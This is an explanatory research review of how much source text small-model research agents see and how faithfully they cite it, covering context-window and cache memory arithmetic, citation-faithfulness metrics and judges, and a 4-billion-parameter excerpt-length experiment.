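# Source exposure and citation faithfulness in small-model research agents

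## What a research agent reads before it writes, and where a false claim can enter

A research agent is a program in which a language model searches for sources, reads some of their text and writes a report with citations. The best-known agents run on very large models in data centres, but the same design works with a small model that can run on a laptop. Here, "small" means up to about 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Small models often cite a source for a claim that the source does not support. Faithfulness is the share of cited claims that their sources do support. When it is low, the model may have been given too little of the source, or it may have been given enough and still written an unsupported claim. The difference matters because more text helps in the first case but probably not in the second.

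### From a question to a cited sentence

Suppose someone asks an agent whether a bus lane in Arden, an invented city, made bus journeys shorter for good. Somewhere on the web is a news item, also invented, of three sentences:

> In March 2024 the city of Arden opened a bus lane on Mill Street. In the first month the average bus journey fell from 24 minutes to 19. By December it was back at 24 minutes, because delivery vans were parking in the lane.

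The agent starts by planning its search, and the model turns the question into queries such as "Arden Mill Street bus lane". The retriever, the search component, returns a ranked list of documents. The agent keeps some of them, usually the top few, and cuts each one to a set length. It then labels the pieces and puts them in a single prompt with the question and the instructions. The generator, the model that writes the report, drafts from that prompt.

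Research agents usually write their citations in the same pass as the prose. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, built a laptop research agent in which the model cites its sources by label as it drafts. *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent* (2025) likewise prompts the model to link statements to documents. Neither method guarantees that a label matches the claim's actual source, because the model generates the label the same way it generates any other text.

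Larger agents repeat this process many times. *Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching* (2026) formalizes an agent that splits the task into sub-questions and works on each in a loop. The agent reasons, issues a query or opens a page, adds the result to its history, and repeats until a stopping rule ends the loop and it has a sub-result. It then composes the answer from the original task and the sub-results, without the pages themselves, so it cannot recover a detail missing from a sub-result at that stage.

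### Four ways to get Arden wrong

The simplest failure happens during retrieval, before the generator reads anything. The retriever finds a press release in which the city celebrates the first month, but misses the news item. The model then writes that the lane permanently cut journeys by five minutes or, if it is more careful, that it did so in the first month. The press release supports the careful version, but the user still gets the wrong answer. A faithfulness check compares a claim only with the source it cites, so it cannot detect that the retriever missed a better one.

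Suppose the retriever finds the news item, but the agent passes only its first 140 characters to the generator. The generator gets two sentences and the first word of the third. If it writes that the lane made journeys shorter for good, the article contradicts the claim, but the contradicting sentence was never in the prompt. Cutting that sentence contributed to the error, but the model also went beyond the text it was given. A careful writer with the same 140 characters would have limited the claim to "in the first month".

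Even with all 223 characters in the prompt, the generator can write that journeys went back to 24 minutes because of the bus lane, or conclude from one street in one city that bus lanes do not work. These are synthesis errors, which are false or unsupported claims that the model writes even though the prompt contains the text needed to get them right.

The claim may also come from the model's parametric memory, which is what it knows from training, rather than from the article. The model may have learned that many cities fine drivers who block bus lanes, written that Arden does so, and then added the article's label. Even if the claim is true, its provenance, or actual source, is memory. Memory can also shape the search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) introduces the term "intrinsic knowledge dependence" for agents that guess an answer from what they already know and then search mainly to confirm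 it.

A reader who has only the finished report and the article often cannot tell these cases apart. "The lane made journeys shorter for good" could come from a cut excerpt, a misreading of the complete text, or a general belief that bus lanes work. Telling them apart requires a record of the text the generator received, or an experiment that changes one stage and keeps the others fixed.

This is also why the usual question of whether an error came from retrieval or synthesis is too coarse. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which presents a search system for research agents, distinguishes which texts a search ranks highly from how much of each text reaches the agent. Standard retrieval scores measure only the ranking. The paper's own recall measure, for instance, credits a document once a search returns its identifier, even if the agent saw only a short snippet. By that measure,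 retrieving 140 characters of the Arden article counts as a success, so the missing December figure looks like the writer's fault. Source exposure, the amount of each source's text that the generator sees while writing, falls between retrieval and synthesis, and a two-way split doesn't separate it from either.

### Tokens, the window and the memory behind it

One reason to cut the sources is the model's limited memory. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, part of Alibaba's documentation for its Qwen models, splits " tokenization" into " token" and "ization", and gives a rule of thumb of three to four characters per token in English. By that rule, the Arden article is about 56 to 74 tokens long. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can have available at once. Models of this type write one token at a time,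 each based on everything before it, so the sources and the growing report share the same window.

Each of those tokens takes up memory. As the model processes a token, every attention layer computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. Later tokens use the keys to find which earlier tokens matter to them, and the values to take information from those tokens. The software keeps both lists so that it need not recompute them for every new word, and engineers call this store the key-value cache. *Minima-KV* (2026) gives its size per token as

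2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for the key and the value, a head is one of several parallel attention units within a layer, and the head dimension is the length of each unit's list.

For Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 36 layers and 8 key-value heads, which 32 query heads share. It does not list the head dimension. The common shortcut, dividing the model's width of 2,560 by its 32 query heads, gives 80, and that is wrong for this model. Qwen's configuration file sets the dimension at 128, and Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, list the same value along with the total of 73,728 stored numbers per token. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number:

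2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, or about 147 kB per token.

*KVSwap* (2025) independently gives a matching figure. It reports a 9 GiB cache for Qwen3-4B with four texts of 16K tokens each, or 147,456 bytes per token (9 GiB divided by 65,536 tokens).

The software can also store the cache at lower precision. According to Ollama, the maker of a widely used program for running models on one's own computer, an 8-bit cache takes about half the memory with very little loss, and a 4-bit cache takes about a quarter. The loss at 4 bits may be more noticeable in longer contexts, where saving memory is most useful.

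| Tokens in the window | Cache at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.2 GB | 0.6 GB | 0.3 GB |
| 32,768 | 4.8 GB | 2.4 GB | 1.2 GB |
| 64,000 | 9.4 GB | 4.7 GB | 2.4 GB |
| 262,144 | 38.7 GB | 19.3 GB | 9.7 GB |

The model's weights take up memory in addition to the cache. *KVSwap* reports 7.5 GiB for the weights at 16 bits, which implies about 4 GB at 8 bits. Each parallel draft needs its own cache, so an agent that drafts four sections at once with 8,192 tokens each needs as much cache memory as a single draft with 32,768 tokens.

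These figures apply to one design. The newer Qwen3.5-4B uses full attention in only 8 of its 32 layers, with 4 key-value heads of dimension 256, so the formula gives about 33 kB per token. The other layers keep a state that does not grow with the text. A window of 32,768 tokens takes about 1.1 GB of cache in this model, slightly less than 8,192 tokens take in the older one.

### Dividing a fixed window

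Whatever its size, the window has to hold the instructions, the sources and the report:

instructions + (number of sources × tokens per source) + report ≤ window.

Chaganti's agent has a context window of 8,192 tokens and a budget of 2,000 for the draft. Assuming a modest 500 tokens for the question and instructions, 5,692 remain for sources. The table shows how many tokens each source gets if all sources get equal shares, both for this window and for one four times as large.

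| Number of sources | Characters per source, 8,192-token window | Characters per source, 32,768-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,400–4,600 | 18,200–24,200 |
| 10 | 1,700–2,300 | 9,100–12,100 |
| 20 | 850–1,100 | 4,500–6,100 |
| 40 | 430–570 | 2,300–3,000 |

A research paper of 50,000 characters is at least 12,500 tokens, too long for the smaller window even on its own. Eighteen sources at 1,500 characters each also exceed it, at 6,750 to 9,000 tokens. A longer report leaves less room for sources. With ten sources, another 1,000 tokens of prose leaves 300 to 400 fewer characters for each. In a fixed window, adding sources therefore improves the odds of including the right one but reduces how much of it the model can read.

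On a laptop with 24 GB of memory, like Chaganti's, the hardware determines rather little of this. The weights at 8 bits and a 32,768-token cache at 16 bits together take about 9 GB. Ollama's *Context length* page recommends at least 64,000 tokens for web search and agents, which would bring the total to about 13.5 GB, before counting the operating system and other programs. The model isn't the limit either. Qwen specifies 32,768 tokens for the original Qwen3-4B, or 131,072 with a method for extending the range, and 262,144 for the later version that Chaganti used. That full length would not fit on such a laptop at 16 bits, because the cache alone would need 38.7 GB. On a phone with 8 GiB, even a 32,768-token cache at 16 bits doesn't fit once the weights have taken 4 GB.

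Below those ceilings, the designer chooses the window size, the number of sources, how much each is cut and the length of the report. More input takes longer to process, which is a fair reason to limit it, but some limits are just defaults that nobody changed. Ollama's context-length page ties the default window to graphics memory, with 4k tokens below 24 GiB and 32k from there to 48 GiB, while its FAQ gives a flat 4,096. An agent with a 4,096-token window has 12,000 to 16,000 characters for everything, including the report. According to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, a lesson in an online course, Ollama drops the oldest messages when the window overflows, with no error and no warning at the default logging level. The generator can therefore receive less source text than the designer intended.

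### Snippets, openings, pages and summaries

Agents also differ in which part of a source they show. The shortest form is the search snippet, a few lines picked for their resemblance to the query. Vuong and colleagues configured three sets of search tools, and in one of them, OpenResearcher, they limited snippets to 180 characters. The agent can then open a document 50 lines at a time, with at most 5,000 characters per view, or search it for an exact phrase. CORE searches passages of up to 1,024 tokens, divides each good match into about 20 overlapping segments, and shows only the best one, which is roughly 100 tokens long. On request, it returns a document's best-matching passage and a neighbouring one. A snippet can come from anywhere in a document, which helps if the decisive sentence resembles the query. But the last sentence about Arden contains neither "bus" nor "Mill Street", so a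 matcher that relied on shared words could easily miss it.

An opening passage is even easier to produce, because the agent simply keeps the start of the text. Chaganti's agent keeps the first 400 to 1,500 characters of each source. In a research paper these are mostly the title and abstract, so a longer excerpt changes the kind of text the generator receives as well as the amount. Vuong and colleagues configured the tools of Tongyi DeepResearch to show up to the first 512 tokens of each retrieved passage, which may come from deep inside the document. Ten full-length results for one query total 5,120 tokens, nearly all the space left for sources in the 8,192-token window described above.

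Other agents pass on the whole page. The one in freeCodeCamp's *Build a Personal AI Web Research Agent with Ollama and Qwen* downloads the top five results and sends all their readable text to a local model. In an agent built with the Deepagents package and described on Hugging Face, search supplies only the addresses, and the tool then fetches each page and returns it in full. Full pages can remove the problem of the missing sentence only if they fit in the model's context window. Five pages of 20,000 characters amount to 25,000 to 33,000 tokens, so some of that text will not reach a laptop model with a small window.

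An agent can avoid the length problem by having a model summarise the page first. Tongyi DeepResearch's "visit" tool, in the same configuration, gives up to 95,000 tokens of a document to a separate model, which returns extracted evidence and a summary of at most 8,192 tokens. The agent in *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent* gives its generator summaries of the top-ranked documents. The generator then depends on what the summary includes and whether it is accurate. If the summary of the Arden article leaves out December, the generator doesn't see it, just as with the 140-character cut, even though a model read the whole article. If the summary gets December wrong, the generator can repeat the summary accurately and still cite the article for something the article does not contain.

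Agents with very large windows face this problem too, because a long enough search fills any window. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an agent that runs on a much larger model with a 256k-token window. Its visit tool has a model answer specific questions about a page. When the text passes a set threshold, the agent discards its entire context and restarts the loop. A log of the pages it opened would overstate its source exposure, since some of that text is no longer in its context when it writes.

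## How the faithfulness of a citation is measured

Measuring faithfulness means deciding whether each citation's source supports the claim. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would accept it after the words "according to the source". For example, if an article says that Arden opened a bus lane in March 2024 but doesn't say that the lane permanently shortened journeys, only the first claim passes the test.

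An evaluator can apply the test only to a statement that makes sense on its own. In "It was back at 24 minutes by December", "it" could be anything, so the evaluator first fills in the missing context. The test also allows some reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the month of his first solo album supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, although the passage never states his age. If the Arden article has the December figure wrong, a claim that repeats the figure is still attributable to the article, because the test does not check whether the source is correct.

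*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into an automatic score. In its benchmark, ALCE, a model answers questions from 100-word passages and cites up to three passages per sentence. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail it, which roughly means that anyone who accepts the passages must accept the sentence. Otherwise it scores 0. The average is ALCE's "citation recall". A second score, "citation precision", is lowered by irrelevant citations. A citation counts as irrelevant if its passage cannot support the sentence alone and the other cited passages still support the sentence without it.

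These formulas are still in use. *Wyvern* (2026), which describes a system for writing illustrated reports, applies them to claims. Other recent work has replaced the yes-or-no verdict with finer labels. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, uses five: supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited.

### From a report to a list of verdicts

The evaluator first splits the report into claims. A sentence can contain several claims, although treating each sentence as one is easier. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of a sentence with four claims, in which airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The source is an interview in which the expert disputes only the point about labour, so three of the four claims hold. The sentence scores 0 if it is treated as one claim and 0.75 if the four are scored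 separately.

Splitting does not reliably make the judge more accurate, either. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, it raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered the accuracy of the paper's own best model by 1.4 points, at two to four times the cost. The splitter can also lose claims. In *GANDR* (2026), which audits legal answers, two law-trained annotators checked the verdicts, but they worked from the software's list of claims, so they could not notice any it had left out.

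Next, the evaluator pairs each claim with its citation and tries to fetch the source. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked 53,090 web addresses cited by ten commercial models and agents. Depending on the model, 3% to 13% of the addresses did not work and were not in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, so they had probably never existed. Agents like Chaganti's cite labels from a fixed collection instead of web addresses, so they cannot make this error.

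Scoring rules differ for claims that cite several sources. ALCE joins the cited passages before judging whether they support the claim, while *MiniCheck* requires at least one document that supports the claim by itself. A sentence that correctly combines two sources can therefore pass under ALCE's rule and fail under *MiniCheck*'s.

### Three kinds of judge

An entailment classifier is a model that reads a text and a claim and estimates whether the text entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Most of the training data for such models consists of single sentences, and they can go badly wrong on whole documents. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, show a classifier that gave a summary a 0.91 probability of being entailed, although nothing in the document supported its third sentence. Their solution is to score every document sentence against every summary sentence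 and keep the best score for each. For the same summary, this gives:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Best score** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

Chaganti's main judge works this way, using windows of source text, and counts a claim as supported if its score is at least 0.5. That cut-off is a convention, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers the measured faithfulness of the same reports in one of Chaganti's runs from 0.67 to 0.49.

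Taking the best window can also give wrong results. A judge that looks at one sentence at a time may reject "The five-minute gain had gone by December", because the claim depends on two sentences of the Arden article. The same judge would probably accept "the bus lane cut the average journey by five minutes", because the second sentence supports it and the rule ignores the third, in which the gain disappears. Wider windows help with both problems but bring back some of the difficulty with long texts.

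A purpose-built checker is a small model trained to judge whether a source supports a claim. *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to write training examples in which support depends on several sentences. GPT-4 takes a fact, writes two sentences that support it only in combination, and builds a document around them. It then writes a second version of the document that leaves out one of the sentences and usually no longer supports the fact. About 14,000 such examples, together with 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, were enough to train a checker with 770 million parameters. HHEM, from the company Vectara, is another purpose-built checker. Chaganti used it as a second judge, and it agreed with the first judge on about 75% of claims.

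The third option is to prompt a large general model. *CompareDR*'s prompt gives the model one claim and passages from the source, and tells it to respect dates, conditions and qualifications and to name the passages behind its verdict. The verdict is "partial" if the source supports only part of the claim. A large model can combine information from distant sentences and explain its verdict, but it costs more. In *MiniCheck*'s comparison, checking about 13,000 claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with the small checker.

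### How often the judges are right

Even people judging the same claims don't always agree. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, two evaluators judged 100 claims and reached a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gao and colleagues' entailment classifier matched 85% of human annotators' verdicts on whether a sentence had full support, with a kappa of 0.70. It matched 78% of their verdicts on individual citations, partly because it can't recognize partial support.

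Automatic citation scores become less reliable once a system optimizes for them. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On one dataset, this raised the automatic score by 8.6 points but raised the score from human raters by only 4.6.

*MiniCheck* compared judges on ten datasets with human labels. It used balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones. Random guessing would score 50%. The paper's own small checker scored 74.7%, GPT-4 75.3% and the simpler SummaC method 67.9%. On ExpertQA, which consists of answers to experts' questions and is probably the closest of the ten to a research report, the small checker and GPT-4 scored only about 59%. These results are for 2024 models, and current ones may do better.

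More recent tests still find large errors. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers agreed with a large-model judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers did not, which implies that the judge rated about 22 percentage points more of the claims as supported. Part of the disagreement came from one system whose claims were hard to interpret, and excluding it raised agreement to 75%. *GANDR*'s checker did better on legal claims. Annotators also questioned about 80% of the claims it flagged, and it caught about 88% of all the claims they questioned. However, its test sample contained equal numbers of each verdict, so the 88% figure could be different for an ordinary set of answers.

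Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested judges on whole reports and on the logs of how agents produced them. They had a model insert a single fault, such as missing evidence, and had two annotators confirm it. A judge passed if it scored the original higher than the damaged copy. The best judges passed on 47.5% of the report pairs, 45.7% of those with a reasoning fault and 54.5% of those with a fault in tool use. Ties counted as failures, so a score below 50% is not necessarily worse than guessing, but even the best judges often failed to score the sound version higher.

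On reports, GPT-5.4 improved from 38.0% to 55.3% and the small model Qwen3-8B from 14.5% to 34.0% when they judged one passage at a time. This gives some support to checking claims individually, although the test did not measure how well judges do when given one claim and its source.

Errors of this size distort absolute scores more than comparisons. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of supported claims and 25% of unsupported ones. A generator with a true faithfulness of 0.50 would score 0.55, and one with 0.70 would score 0.67. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, but the better generator still scores higher. This comparison is reliable only if the judge has the same error rates for both generators. Different judges may have different error rates, so when two studies use different judges, a faithfulness of 0.58 in one and 0.65 in the other is weak evidence about which model cites better.

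### One report, six scores

An invented report about the Arden bus lane has ten sentences. Two introduce the topic and need no citation. Three make claims but cite nothing. The other five cite one source each: A, B, C, D and X. The judge finds support for the claims that cite A, B and X, but not for those that cite C and D. The test has ten gold sources, A to J. The retriever found five of them, A to E, and three other sources, X, Y and Z.

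| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | supported cited claims ÷ cited claims | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Supported-claim rate | supported cited claims ÷ claims that need a citation | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| Gold recall | gold sources cited ÷ gold sources | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Retrieval recall | gold sources retrieved ÷ gold sources | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Utilization | retrieved gold sources cited ÷ gold sources retrieved | 4/5 = 0.80 |
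| Trustworthy coverage | faithfulness × gold recall | 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 |

As long as the agent cites only what it retrieved, three of these measures are linked:

gold recall = retrieval recall × utilization.

Here gold recall is 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40. The retriever missed five gold sources, and the generator left out only one of those it received, so a better generator could have raised gold recall to 0.50 at most.

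Papers use "citation recall" for two different measures. Gao and colleagues and *Wyvern* use it for the supported-claim rate, which is computed over sentences, while Chaganti uses it for gold recall, which is computed over sources. Their values in the example, 0.38 and 0.40, are close only by coincidence. "Citation precision" also varies in meaning. Gao and colleagues use it to measure whether citations help to support the sentences they are attached to, while Chaganti uses it for the share of cited sources that are gold, which is 4/5 in the example.

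Faithfulness on its own is easy to inflate. If the agent deletes the citations to C and D but keeps the sentences, faithfulness rises from 0.60 to 1.00, but the report is no better supported and the supported-claim rate stays at 0.38. Faithfulness leaves out every sentence without a citation. In Chaganti's eight main runs, 51% to 64% of sentences had none, though some may not have needed one.

A true claim that cites the wrong source has the opposite problem. If the generator takes the December figure from the Arden article but cites the city's press release, the claim counts as unsupported, even though the generator read and understood the right text. The penalty is fair because a reader who follows the citation can't confirm the claim, but it doesn't measure how well the model reads.

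Chaganti describes trustworthy coverage as rewarding only claims that are both supported and correctly attributed, but the formula multiplies two averages that may concern different claims. In the example, supported claims cite only two gold sources, A and B. If the judge had accepted the claim that cites C and rejected the one that cites X, supported claims would cite three gold sources, but the score would still be 0.24.

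### A source that agrees and a source that was used

A cited source can fully support a claim that did not come from it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call support alone "correctness" in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They consider a citation faithful only if the source was in the prompt, supports the claim and influenced it. An entailment judge cannot check the last condition because it receives only the finished sentence and the source.

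Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built to answer questions from documents, for citations that fail this condition. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. Because the trials were staged, these percentages do not show how often ordinary citations fail the condition.

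The paper attributes this to "post-rationalization", in which the model answers from memory and then looks for a matching source. But a model that took its answer from the right document could also add a citation to any other text with the same words. The experiment is good evidence that a model can cite a text because its words match, but much weaker evidence about where the answers came from.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal workings of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them changed the model's tendency to start a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer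 was not among the strongest influences. The questions asked for single facts and the main experiments used one short document at a time, so citation may work differently in a long report.

In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that research agents should link every key claim to its evidence, show where sources conflict, and be scored on both. This would make claims easier to check, but a link would not prove that the model based the claim on that evidence, because the model can add the link after writing the claim.

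### The judge's own source exposure

A judge can confirm a claim only from the text it receives. If it gets only the first 140 characters of the Arden article, it will reject the correct claim that journeys were back at 24 minutes by December. *RefVerifier* (2026), which describes a tool for checking references in scientific manuscripts, reports this problem. For some paywalled papers, the tool retrieved only the first pages and returned "Not Supported" instead of warning that it could not read the rest. *CompareDR* has an "insufficient material" label for such cases. Chaganti's collection has a similar limit, since 406 of its 1,062 documents contain only a title, an abstract and a snippet.

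How much of a source the judge should read depends on what is being measured. Giving the judge only the generator's excerpt tests whether the generator kept to the text it was given, while giving it the whole source tests whether a reader who opens the source will find the claim there. For example, if a generator is given only a paper's abstract and correctly guesses a result from page nine, a judge with the abstract rejects the claim and a judge with the full paper accepts it.

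When an experiment varies how much of each source the generator receives, the amount the judge receives can distort the result. If the judge's text grows along with the generator's, some claims will gain support only because the judge now has the paragraph that confirms them, even if the generator would have written the same claims from a shorter excerpt. If the judge always receives just the opening, the bias runs the other way, because a generator with longer excerpts can write accurate claims about passages the judge doesn't have. A fair comparison therefore gives the judge the same text of each source, preferably all of it, however much the generator receives.

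## An experiment on source length with one 4-billion-parameter model

In July 2026, Chaganti published an experiment that varied how much of each source a small model was given while writing, and kept the model, the tasks and the search method the same. Half the runs used the gold sources, so search could not fail, and the other half used whatever the retriever found. If longer excerpts make citations more faithful, short excerpts cause some of the unsupported claims. Low faithfulness even with long excerpts from the gold sources would mean that something else causes the rest.

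### The tasks and the eight runs

The tasks come from *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for research agents. It uses 63 papers from computer science and neighbouring fields, all posted between April and June 2025 and accepted at conferences. In each task, an AI system receives a paper's abstract and has to write the paper's "related work" section, which describes and cites earlier research. One paper is about using language models to design tax policy, and another is about the network costs of two ways of running server software. Each paper's own references provide a list of sources that a good answer might cite.

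Chaganti used each paper's title and abstract as a research question, which the agent answered with a cited report. The gold sources are papers that the original paper cites, averaging 17.7 per task and ranging from 2 to 35. These lists seem incomplete, because Patel and colleagues count an average of 23 different references per related-work section. The benchmark's data card, *DeepScholarBench Dataset*, lists 1,630 citations, or about 26 per paper. Chaganti does not explain the difference.

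The agent searches a fixed collection of 1,062 documents, made up of the 63 papers and the papers they cite. Every gold source is in the collection, so if a report doesn't cite one, either the retriever missed it or it was lost between the search and the finished draft. In a live web search, the source might also have been unavailable.

The generator is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with weights stored at 8 bits. The retriever merges the rankings from a keyword search and a search by meaning. The model writes from the retrieved sources in half the runs, which Chaganti calls the "naive" arm, and from gold sources in the other half, the "oracle" arm. Each run cuts every source to its first 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,500 characters. The four lengths and two kinds of source make eight runs of 63 reports each, with about 9,200 cited claims in total.

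Chaganti predicted that longer excerpts would raise faithfulness, and that the gain would be larger with gold sources than with retrieved ones. The first prediction was far from certain, because some earlier studies had found that models cited worse when given more text.

### What happened to faithfulness

| Sources | Characters per source | Faithfulness | Gold recall | Trustworthy coverage | Cited claims per report | Sentences without a citation |
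|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 400 | 0.367 | 0.625 | 0.225 | 14.7 | 63.5% |
| Gold | 800 | 0.513 | 0.627 | 0.309 | 17.2 | 57.9% |
| Gold | 1,200 | 0.524 | 0.605 | 0.301 | 18.1 | 57.8% |
| Gold | 1,500 | 0.580 | 0.604 | 0.328 | 18.0 | 57.8% |
| Retrieved | 400 | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.179 | 19.2 | 51.2% |
| Retrieved | 800 | 0.554 | 0.392 | 0.216 | 19.9 | 52.9% |
| Retrieved | 1,200 | 0.572 | 0.394 | 0.219 | 18.6 | 57.6% |
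| Retrieved | 1,500 | 0.581 | 0.396 | 0.222 | 20.7 | 53.8% |

Longer excerpts raised faithfulness with both gold and retrieved sources, and most of the gain came between 400 and 800 characters. That step added 0.146 of the total gain of 0.213 with gold sources, and 0.108 of the 0.135 with retrieved sources.

The longer excerpts raised faithfulness mostly by helping the model add supported claims, not by making it write fewer claims. The number of supported claims per report, roughly estimated by multiplying the number of claims by faithfulness, rose from 5 to 10 with gold sources and from 9 to 12 with retrieved ones. The number of unsupported claims fell by only about two in each case, to 8 and 9 respectively.

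At 400 characters, the model was less faithful with the gold sources than with the retrieved ones. Chaganti suggests that the gold sources lead the model to make harder claims, which it cannot support from so little text. By 1,500 characters, the difference had disappeared.

All eight runs use the same 63 tasks, so Chaganti compared them task by task with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference between two runs on each task, ranks the differences by size, and compares the rank totals of the increases and decreases. The rank-biserial correlation puts this comparison on a scale from −1 to 1. A value of 0.88 means the increases account for 94% of the sum of all ranks.

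| Comparison | Mean difference | 95% interval | p | Rank-biserial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, 1,500 against 400 characters, gold | +0.213 | 0.17 to 0.26 | < 0.001 | 0.88 |
| Faithfulness, 1,500 against 400 characters, retrieved | +0.135 | 0.08 to 0.19 | < 0.001 | 0.63 |
| Faithfulness at 1,500 characters, gold against retrieved | +0.001 | −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.86 | −0.03 |
| Coverage, 1,500 against 400 characters, retrieved | +0.043 | 0.02 to 0.07 | < 0.001 | 0.58 |
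| Gold recall at 1,500 characters, gold against retrieved | +0.209 | 0.16 to 0.26 | < 0.001 | 0.98 |
| Gain in faithfulness, gold against retrieved | +0.078 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.04 | not given |

The two gains in faithfulness and the gap in gold recall remain significant after a correction for the number of tests. The result in the last row does not, so the evidence that gold sources benefit more from longer excerpts is only suggestive.

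Chaganti repeated the analysis with the main judge's cut-off at values from 0.3 to 0.7 instead of only at 0.5. At 0.3, the gains from longer excerpts are 0.194 with gold sources and 0.092 with retrieved ones. At 0.7, the gains are 0.225 and 0.146. At 1,500 characters, the difference between gold and retrieved sources never exceeds 0.016.

The second judge, Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open, confirmed the gains but not the exact match at 1,500 characters:

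| Characters per source | Main judge: gold | Main judge: retrieved | Difference | HHEM: gold | HHEM: retrieved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.367 | 0.446 | −0.079 | 0.419 | 0.438 | −0.019 |
| 800 | 0.513 | 0.554 | −0.041 | 0.504 | 0.551 | −0.047 |
| 1,200 | 0.524 | 0.572 | −0.048 | 0.585 | 0.581 | +0.004 |
| 1,500 | 0.580 | 0.581 | −0.001 | 0.645 | 0.607 | +0.038 |

The two judges agreed on 75% of individual claims. Each accepted about half of the claims, so chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, and the resulting kappa is 0.50, which is only moderate. This makes the similar gains more convincing, because both judges found that longer excerpts help even though they often disagreed about individual claims.

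### Chaganti's conclusion

Chaganti concludes that exposure limits faithfulness, because the model supports its claims equally well from gold and retrieved sources once it sees enough of each. The paper also concludes that retrieval limits coverage, because gold recall stays near 0.40 with retrieved sources, however long the excerpts are. The retriever finds 43% of the gold sources and the model cites 91% to 93% of those, so most of the loss happens during retrieval.

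Chaganti advises lengthening the excerpts first and then working on retrieval, which the paper calls "the only remaining lever" for coverage. The paper advises against starting with a larger model or with a loop that repairs finished drafts. In a separate test, the repair loop raised faithfulness but did little for coverage. Chaganti also treats the result as qualifying Sanchit Pandey's finding that models below 7 billion parameters often miss an answer even when they have the right passage.

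With ten sources, lengthening each excerpt by 1,100 characters adds roughly 2,750 to 3,700 input tokens, a large part of an 8,192-token window. Chaganti says longer excerpts add little overhead because, with retrieved sources, they add only about 235 output tokens and each task still takes about 45 seconds. But the 235 tokens are the extra length of the report and don't include the extra input.

The evidence that longer excerpts helped this model is fairly good. The broader conclusion, that exposure is what limits faithfulness and retrieval is what limits coverage, has much weaker support. The objections and calculations below are not in the paper unless credited to Chaganti.

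### The claims that remain unsupported

Even when the agent saw 1,500 characters of the right ("gold") sources, the main judge rejected 42% of its cited claims. That figure ranges from 31% to 49% depending on the cut-off, and HHEM rejected about 36%. Nearly quadrupling the text closed only a third of the gap to perfect faithfulness with gold sources, and a quarter with retrieved ones. Chaganti acknowledges that the agent "is not yet a reliable citer".

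The remaining 42% could have several causes. The evidence for some claims may appear in the source after the excerpt ends. The model may also have misread the excerpt, written from memory or attached the wrong label, and the judge will have rejected some sound claims. Chaganti did not sort the rejected claims by cause. He also did not test the model on titles alone, so it is unclear how many claims it could have supported without reading any of the text.

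If exposure were the limiting factor, faithfulness should keep rising as the excerpts get longer. Between 1,200 and 1,500 characters, it rose by 0.056 with gold sources but by only 0.009 with retrieved ones. The result for retrieved sources looks more like a plateau, although one small step is not enough to establish that.

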